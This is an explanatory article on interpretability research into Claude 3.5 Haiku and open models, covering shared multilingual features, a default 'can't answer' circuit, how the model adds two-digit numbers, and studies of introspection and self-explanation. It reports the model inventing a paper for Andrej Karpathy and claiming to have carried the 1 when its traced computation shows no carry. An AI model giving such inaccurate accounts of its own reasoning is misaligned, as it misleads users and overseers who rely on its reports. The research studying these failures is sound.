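The first two swaps are the best evidence for a mechanism shared across languages. The new features came from English prompts, yet they worked in the French and Chinese sentences, and the answers stayed in French and Chinese. If the model had separate circuits for each language, features taken from an English prompt should have had little effect in French and Chinese sentences.

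Swapping the operation required unnaturally strong activation, though. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the original synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times the original level, and this threshold was similar in all three languages.

The graphs also miss an important step. The features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, but the method holds attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their approach. The swap shows that these features control which operation the model performs, but it doesn't show how the model performs it.

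To see whether the sharing extends beyond short prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they measured

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the sets of features active anywhere in the two versions. If each version activates 100 features and 50 are the same, there are 150 different features in total and the overlap is one third. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline.

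The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers had much more in common across languages. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic reports that the shared proportion was more than twice as high in Haiku. The company suggests that Claude can therefore learn something in one language and use it in another, but this experiment did not test that.

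English still has an advantage over other languages. The features for "large" often act more strongly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents, which depend more on additional features for saying the word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features work mostly by reducing interference with the English answer. One of them suppresses a feature that promotes the word for "large" in languages such as French and lowers the score of the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and English is the default output. In this account the model needs extra input from language-specific features to answer in another language, but it doesn't translate the question into English.

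Earlier researchers disagreed about whether models work through English when they produce other languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) cite findings that a model's intermediate layers predict an English word before the word in the target language, which would suggest that the model does work through English. They also cite evidence of grammatical features common to several languages.

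Claude's training text is not public, so outsiders cannot vary it to see whether the sharing depends on English. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then scored each transcoder feature by

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$. After rescaling, a feature that responds to only one language scores 0 and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. The average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English.

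A model trained on the other four languages, with no English, showed the same curve. So a model can develop shared features without a dominant language, though a large share of English in the training text might still explain why English is Claude's default. Models with only four layers did not show the curve.

These researchers could also change the output language by intervening on a few features in the final layers. Lindsey and colleagues had done this with features in the first layers. The results are compatible because the late features in the smaller models get their information about the language from earlier layers.

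### Declining to answer by default

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and replies that it cannot find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Without the chat format, the same model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Pretraining makes a guess like this reasonable, because such a sentence nearly always names a sport. Later training taught the model to avoid such guesses when it replies as an assistant.

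The graph for the first word of the apology suggests that the model declines by default, rather than because it looks for facts about Batkin and finds none. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that get direct input from features active on chat prompts in general. Features for unfamiliar names, which respond to the tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names, add to this input. Other features push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

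The model answers "Basketball" when asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Features for Jordan activate features for known people and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, which is on by default, so the model answers.

Besides switching off the default, the model has to produce the name of the sport. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model did this when it completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Features for "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of several sports, while features for Jordan raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Suppressing either group of features affected the answer strongly and the other group less, so the two paths run mostly in parallel, much like the two routes to "Austin".

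When Lindsey and colleagues activated the features for known people and known answers in the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model give an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical".

The model also gives false answers without any intervention. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who did not write it. It declined to answer when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study. None of the "known answer" features identified earlier were active for Batson, and activating them made the model invent a paper.

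Several of these features were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them made the "can't answer" features much stronger and eventually made the model decline to answer. The model probably recognised his name and treated that as a sign that it had the answer.

Anthropic's announcement describes such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy error doesn't quite fit that description, since the model chose a paper from his own field. Once it had begun to answer, it made a plausible guess from the information it had. Anthropic also found that, once Claude has begun a sentence, features for grammar and self-consistency tend to make it finish the sentence before changing course.

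Training a model to refuse may not easily correct this kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a class of false answers whose activations differ from subject to subject. After training on 1,000 examples paired with refusals, a model refused only 33% of new questions in this class. The Karpathy answer may belong to this class, but nobody has tested that.

### Results that did not fit

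Lindsey and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar-name features cause the model to decline by activating them in the Jordan prompt. This was not enough to produce an apology. Most of their other interventions on this circuit worked as expected, but only at strengths well above the features' normal activations. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A later experiment on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 model shows why the strength of steering matters. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined features that other researchers had linked to known and unknown names. Strong steering with the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. They also tested changing the feature only at the name's last token. Setting it to a high value within its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage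 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it far above that range raised the share by 12 points.

The feature for known names did no better. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used the common name of a thing instead of a rare alias. Copying all the activations at the end of the name from the common-name question to the alias question recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it, so the information was at that position but not in this feature.

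These were single features in a smaller model, while Claude's circuit involves groups of features, so the result does not refute Batkin and Jordan's account. But it does mean that strong interventions alone cannot show how much the model normally relies on a feature.

Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between known and unknown names, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Copying its value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined. The reverse copy eliminated only 7% of that difference. Changing this value can therefore make the model decline, but the model seems to have other ways of reaching the same decision, or later layers may compensate when the value is replaced.

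A model can also represent that a name is invented without refusing to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identifies a direction that perfectly separates invented names from real ones, but this direction lowers the scores of words that begin a refusal. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model tended to repeat the start of the name instead of refusing.

It is also unclear how far the default extends beyond Claude. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question $x$, they computed

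$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{decline}}(x)$$

Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the score of the most likely first token of an answer, and $z_{\text{decline}}$ is the score of the most likely first token of a phrase such as "I don't know". A positive difference means the model is about to answer. On average, the difference was zero or positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

The researchers then split this difference into contributions from each attention head and MLP layer. Contributions towards answering tended to come in earlier layers. Contributions towards declining came later and often did not outweigh them. Even on unanswerable questions that a model correctly declined, the running total favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers.

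This looks like the opposite of Claude's behavior, which is to decline by default unless it recognizes the name. But most of these questions had no definite answer or lacked necessary context, rather than involving an unfamiliar name. Nguyen and colleagues also measured whole heads and layers, which can combine features with opposite effects. Tracing the Batkin and Jordan prompts in one of the open models would compare them more directly.

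## Adding two numbers without carrying

Labels such as "known answer" and "can't answer" depend on how researchers interpret the text in which a feature is active. Researchers can check addition features more strictly because there are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They can run the model on all of them and see exactly which ones activate a feature.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gets all 10,000 sums of this form right. The model writes "95" as a single token, so it has to work out both digits in one forward pass. Anthropic reports in its announcement that one path estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit, and that the model neither recalls a memorised answer nor carries the 1 as in the school method.

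### A rough size and an exact last digit

The path for the last digit starts with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. At the "=" sign, these lead to a feature for adding the two, which Lindsey and colleagues write as "_6 + _9". This feature activates others for sums that end in 5. The researchers call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature because, like an entry in a printed table, it links a property of the inputs to a property of the answer. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers.

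The path that estimates the size of the sum uses approximate values. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates a lookup-table feature for adding roughly 36 and roughly 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. In the last layers, the size and the last digit together activate a feature for sums ending in 95 and raise the score of "95".

These two pieces of information are enough because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart. Any ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, contain each last digit exactly once, and the only one of these that ends in 5 is 95. In general, if the last digit is known, an estimate $m$ is sure to identify the true sum $s$ when

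$$|m - s| < 5$$

The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to an estimate of 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. A range of 6 either side of 92 contains only 95. A range of 8 either side, from 84 to 100, contains both, so the method would fail.

Features raise the scores of tokens rather than strictly filtering them by range, so a wide range can still work if it favours 95 over 85. Suppose the last-digit path adds 5 to the score of every number ending in 5, while the size path adds 4 to "95" and 1 to "85". The totals are 9 and 6, which makes "95" about 20 times as probable. If the size path added nearly the same amount to both, they would be about equally probable.

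In the school method, the carried 1 determines whether the answer is 85 or 95. The tens digits show only that the sum is thirty-something plus fifty-something, which is between 80 and 98, so either answer fits. Claude's size path can rule out 85 because it represents the two numbers more precisely than their tens digits do. None of the steps the researchers describe passes a 1 from the ones to the tens, although Claude, when asked, says it carried the 1.

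### Plotting a feature over every sum

To see what each feature responds to, the researchers use an operand plot, named for the two numbers being added (the operands). Each point on its 100-by-100 grid shows how active the feature is at the "=" sign for one sum, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The earlier paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) includes similar plots for individual neurons.

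The table shows the pattern each feature would make if it matched its label exactly, taking "near 92" to mean 88 to 97.

| Feature | Pattern in the plot | Active points out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Second number ends in 9 | Ten parallel lines | 1,000 |
| One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | Separate dots at regular intervals | 200 |
| Sum ends in 5 | Twenty diagonal lines | 1,000 |
| Sum is near 92 | One broad diagonal band | 935 |

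A lookup-table feature for last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. A feature for the sum appears as diagonals, because all pairs with the same sum lie on one diagonal. The broad band overlaps only one of the twenty diagonals, the one where every sum is 95.

The operand plots also exposed mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features only from ordinary text, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one representing any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow it. The plots distinguish the two, since only a feature for sums ending in 5 is active for 7 + 8. The team also found it hard to tell how precise the approximate features were. They expect such mistakes to be much worse for features such as those involved in refusals, which can't be checked against a grid.

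The plots help to explain why the model needs lookup-table features at all. Suppose a feature gets one contribution $f(a)$ from the first number and another $g(b)$ from the second, so that its total input is $u(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$. Then

$$u(1,4) + u(2,3) = u(1,3) + u(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both inputs on the left to be above its threshold. At least one on the right would then be above it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not make 5.

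The model therefore needs an intermediate step to get from separate information about two numbers to a general feature for their sum. Lookup-table features provide that step. Each covers a limited set of combinations, and later features collect the results. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 gets input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

### Suppressing one path at a time

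To test the two paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path.

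The researchers warn against reading much into which wrong last digit the model gives. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But when they suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. Both wrong answers stayed in the nineties, as expected if the path that estimates the sum's size still worked.

Reversing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's probabilities over a range of about five numbers, so the remaining paths still locate the sum fairly closely. Reversing the later feature for sums ending in 95 spread the probabilities over a wider range.

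The smaller 18-layer research model has similar but less precise features, and gets 98.6% of the sums right. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the lower precision may explain its errors. They found that most of the connections among 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition made sense given the features' operand plots. Almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the very last layers.

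### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues also found the "_6 + _9" feature active in many texts that contain no written sum. One is a badly scanned astronomical table that lists when measurements began and ended. Each previous measurement lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The next began at minute 6, and the feature is active where the model predicts that it ended at minute 45.

In another text, a table of business costs goes from $26,880 one month to $35,820 the next. The researchers describe this as a regular increase of $8,970, although that would give $35,850. The feature may be active because the thousands rise by 9, from 26 to 35.

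The third example is an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication the model has to predict. The journal was founded in 1960 and volume numbers go up by one a year, so the calculation is

$$1959 + 36 = 1995$$

The attribution graph contains five kinds of feature also found in plain sums. They combine with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. The model again uses an approximate value and an exact last digit.

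The researchers then replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the expected change if the features supply the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original features had little direct effect on the year, but it changed the later features that represent the sum enough to alter the prediction.

This experiment is better evidence of reuse than the two tables, where the researchers observed that the feature was active but report no intervention. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and how it finds the numbers to add.

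### A sum inside a larger problem

A lookup-table feature that always made the model write its result would cause errors in longer calculations. Given the Python code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, the model has to use 9 without writing it. It correctly continues with "27".

In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" by default. Other features represent the type of expression and indicate that a multiplication is still to come. When these are active, the 4 + 5 features also activate later steps that use 9 as an intermediate value, just as the model uses "Texas" to get from "Dallas" to "Austin".

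Lindsey and colleagues think this may be a general strategy, in which the same lookup-table features do the basic arithmetic in many problems and features representing the context determine what the model does with the result. They call the graph suggestive, and one expression isn't enough to show that the strategy is general.

### Many simple rules

The study by Nikankin and colleagues appeared about five months before Anthropic's papers and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia with 6.9 billion and GPT-J with 6 billion. The researchers concluded that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", each stored in individual neurons, rather than applying a general procedure or recalling memorised answers.

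One example is "226 − 68 =", for which the answer is 158. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one neuron is most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron makes a small contribution, and the right answer gets the highest total score.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. A program assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that most activated the neuron and the problems the rule should cover had an overlap above 0.6. It matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. The researchers had identified the types of rule by looking at the plots, and neurons that met the 0.6 threshold could also respond to other things.

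The researchers then switched off all the neurons assigned to a rule, one rule at a time. On problems the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several rules support each answer.

More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors do not seem to come from a shortage of rules. But together, the rules raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

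### Numbers as positions on a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied the same Pythia model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and GPT-J on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Pythia got 77.2% of the sums right, Llama 98.0% and GPT-J 80.5%.

They found that much of a model's representation of a number $a$ fits the formula

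$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots\right]$$

with the periods $T$ equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. Here $B(a)$ is a list of nine values, and the matrix $C$ converts them into the model's activations. The value $a$ increases steadily, and each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a circle. Moving along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, so the researchers call this a generalised helix.

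Each circle works like a clock dial, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a dial with ten positions, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The total is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On a dial with a hundred positions, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

The second dial gives the whole answer in principle, but its positions are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 10° would put the result off by almost three. Positions on the ten-position dial are 36° apart, so the same error would still leave 5 as the nearest digit. In these terms, the second dial can provide the rough size of the answer and the ten-position dial its exact last digit, and Claude combines the two.

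In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into a score for the answer. To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then restored the original number's activations at one layer. Restoring the real activations raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Restoring only the helix approximation raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size.

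The important missing step is how the layers combine two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses an identity such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but they could not isolate this calculation. The dial method itself was first proposed for small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between the inputs to a small model's neurons and a sum of two cosines, one for each number. But that model also learned modular addition, for which dials are a natural fit, so it says little about how models trained on general text add.

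### Rules and rotation in the same model

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models add without an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described an algorithm, yet both groups examined GPT-J and Pythia. Much of the conflict disappears because they describe different parts of the same computation. Nikankin and colleagues would interpret a neuron that is active near 5 on the ten-position dial as a rule for results ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark could approximate the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these approximations, the neurons retained about 75% of their performance.

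The accounts still differ over how much of a model's addition rotation explains. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that the wave-like features found earlier were only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may combine the dial method with others. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with both accounts. Claude's features include many of the same rules and resemble more and less precise versions of the dial method. But some important features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, do not fit a wave description. They also describe the connections between rules, and propose "graph of heuristics" as a better name than "bag". They did not look for the helix itself in Claude.

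Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could find the answer by moving six places round that circle.

Copying part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the August question into a sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting these larger numbers, the second experiment gave the predicted result in over 60% of cases, and it never produced a month. The confusion with 114 makes sense if the model uses dials, because 14 and 114 are at the same position on every dial whose period divides 100.

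The researchers traced this addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. These neurons form separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A single neuron can therefore seem to follow a simple rule, while the groups together carry out the rotation. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, much as Claude reuses "_6 + _9" in citations.

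Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They did this by moving the sum to another position on dials they had found using plain addition problems, but they had to make the new signal ten times its normal size. They take this as a sign that changing the dials alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

### Carrying and longer numbers

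All these addition experiments used models that read two- or three-digit numbers as single tokens. Carrying may matter more in a model that reads and writes each digit separately. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model only on addition and found that it split the work into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different procedures for different digit positions.

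*The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks for carrying in large language models. It trains probes to decode the incoming carry and the correct digit from the activations at each step of the answer. When a digit is one too low, the paper infers that the model lost a carry, and when a digit is one too high, it infers that the model added a carry it shouldn't have.

An answer that is too low by ten is, on its own, weak evidence that a model carries. A model that answered 85 to 36 + 59 might have failed to add the carried 1, but it might also have computed the last digit correctly and estimated the size of the sum too low. Finding the carry with a probe would not be conclusive either, unless an intervention showed that the model uses it.

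Good performance on short sums also doesn't guarantee a method that works for numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used probes to look for the remainders that dials represent, such as a number's last digit. Accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits even when models represented these remainders better. According to the paper, longer sums test both representing the numbers and applying the procedure to them, and its probes do not fully separate these abilities.

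## Why a model misdescribes how it got an answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got 95, it said it had used the method taught in school, adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1 and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The model might add differently in a conversation than on a bare prompt such as "calc: 36+59=", so the researchers also traced how it produced "95" in this conversation. They found the same set of features as before, which means the model's explanation was wrong about this particular answer.

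The explanation is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the explanation includes a carry that is not in the graph and leaves out the estimate of the sum's size.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training directly shaped how it adds by strengthening whatever procedure made the right answers more probable. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, which mostly describe carrying.

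The researchers traced how the model computed the sum, but they do not report tracing how it produced the explanation. Their account of where the explanation came from is therefore a plausible hypothesis, and less evidence supports it than supports their account of the sum.

### Three other possible reasons

"How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification. A teacher who asks it usually wants to see working that someone else can check, and the model's reply is a good example. A model might reply this way even if it could also describe its internal steps, so a single exchange can't show that it lacks that ability.

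A better test is to ask about causes in a way that a justification can't answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 whether removing the hint would change its answer. They had chosen the questions so that removing it would change the answer in roughly half of them, but the model said it would only 8.6% of the time. Although the model and the kind of question are different here, the result suggests that clearer wording would not be enough to get an accurate account.

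Another possibility is that the model has no usable record of how it did the sum by the time it explains it. Attention can still draw on the activations behind "95", but each layer can use only what earlier layers computed, so anything the model worked out in its last layers is mostly unavailable. The features for the last digits and the approximate sizes come earlier, so some record of them should be available.

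*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models consult such records. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

In other runs, adding a direction for "bread" to the activations at positions before the reply made the model claim more often that it had meant to say the word. Adding the direction after the reply did not have a similar effect, so the model must have been checking the reply against its earlier activations. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other models showed it to some degree.

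So a record can survive and a model can use it, at least for a question about a single word. The model used its earlier activations to decide whether it had intended to say "bread", but once it accepted the word as its own choice, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

A summary can leave out steps, as "I drove to work" leaves out changing gears, but the steps it includes should be correct. The model's explanation includes a carry, which the model did not perform. The explanation is still a fair summary for someone who only wants to check that 95 is correct.

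The interventions on the bare prompt are evidence against a carry. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for adding a 6 and a 9, the model's other paths still placed the sum within a range of about five numbers. If the tens digit had depended on a 1 carried from that step, losing the step should have made 85 a serious candidate. The difference also matters to users because carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who believes the explanation may expect the model to be just as reliable on much longer sums.

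### Injecting a concept and asking about it

None of this shows what models can report accurately. This is hard to test because a model's statements about itself may imitate human ones, and usually nobody knows what the correct report would be. Lindsey got around this by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model about it.

To get a direction for a word, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. In the test, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. He added the direction for one of 50 randomly chosen words to the activations in some trials and nothing in others.

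A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injected thought before it named the concept, and then named it correctly. The order matters because steering tends to make a model write about the injected concept anyway. Once "bread" appears in its reply, the model can easily infer from that text that it is thinking about bread, which it can't do before it has written the word.

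Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best steering strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought. In one example, Lindsey injected the difference between the model's activations on text in capitals and on ordinary text, and the model reported something related to loudness or shouting.

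He also checked for duller explanations:

- Injecting a concept might simply make the model more inclined to say yes. But the same directions did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no.
- The model might claim to detect a thought because that gives it an excuse to mention the word. When the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.
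- Any disturbance might set off a detection. Random directions did so in only 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much stronger.

However, the prompt matters a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 trials looked like real detection. Even in successful trials, researchers can verify only the detection and the name of the concept. A remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may be invented, like the reason for "bread".

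Lindsey calls a report introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state's influence on the report must not pass through words the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, and not merely be inclined to say the word for it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

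The explanation "I carried the 1" fails on accuracy, and it probably fails on dependence too if the model learned the phrase from people's explanations. Detecting one strong concept is also much easier than describing a sum, which involves many features acting in a particular order.

### Which contents a model can put into words

A model's activations hold far more information than appears in its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) examines which part of that information the model can report. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

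The researchers looked for directions in the activations that, on average, make the model more likely to say a particular token, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final layer's activations at that position or a later one, $t'$. The average runs over positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then converting the result into token scores, as the model does after its last layer, gives a list of the words the activation makes the model more likely to say. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model could put into words in general, not just what it is about to say in one text.

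The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. About 25 of its directions are clearly active at any moment. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such directions can combine to form. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

To test whether a model's reports depend on the J-space part of its representations, which had only 6–7% of the variance, researchers told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the J-space part of the representation of its choice or the rest of that representation with the same part from another item's. The new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

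That gap is less surprising than it looks because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, which builds in some connection to what the model reports. Experiments that compare a report with another use of the same information are more informative.

In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of a fixed width. When it continued the passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-space at twenty positions in the text.

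The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The model now answered "65", but it still broke the line in the same place when it continued the passage. When asked for the first letter of the count, it changed its answer from "F" to "S". Eleven passages gave much the same result.

The model therefore uses some information without the J-space, and it can bring that information into the J-space when a question requires it. According to Anthropic's summary, the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

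This suggests a fuller explanation of why the model says it carried the 1. Short sums may be routine enough to run outside the J-space, as the line breaks do. If the intermediate steps never reach a form the model can report, it has no information that would contradict the familiar explanation taught in school. But the paper's evidence on numbers is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, so the result of each operation did reach the J-space.

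The steps within a single addition may be different. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, the researchers swapped one item for another and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. Swaps of number words worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match the lens's directions for number words. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, so it could miss "near 92" and "ends in 5" even if the model were able to report them.

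The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of the information the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the paper from the perspective of that theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while Anthropic was still working on the paper, which changed partly in response.

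### Training a model to describe itself

If models explain sums badly because they learned from human explanations, training them on correct explanations of their own computation should help. This is what Li and colleagues tried. They used interpretability tools to find the right answer to a question about a model, then trained a copy of the model to give it. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p\big(T(M, q) \mid q\big)\right]$$

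Here $q$ is a question about the original model $M$, and $T(M, q)$ is the tool's answer. The loss is the same kind as in pretraining, but the target text now depends on what happens inside $M$.

In one set of questions, the copy had to predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers ran Qwen3 on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how the answer changed. Another set was about the hints in multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the copy's predictions were exactly right.

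| Who predicts Qwen3's behaviour | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 after the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Most of the improvement on replaced activations came from the training itself, since Llama, a different model of the same size, learned to predict Qwen3 nearly as well as Qwen3 did. Li and colleagues call Qwen3's remaining advantage in describing itself "privileged access."

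A model can have privileged access without anything like looking inward. In a third task, the models described what activates particular features of Llama 3.1. The older Llama 3, which has similar activations, did as well as Llama 3.1 itself, and a much larger Llama did slightly worse. Similar activations seem to help more than being the same model or a more capable one. In the hint task, a model could also work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that with the answer it gave, without consulting any record of how it reached the answer it gave.

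Training also changed the copy, so its explanations describe the original model rather than the copy. Li and colleagues accept this as a simplification, and they warn that people should still check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

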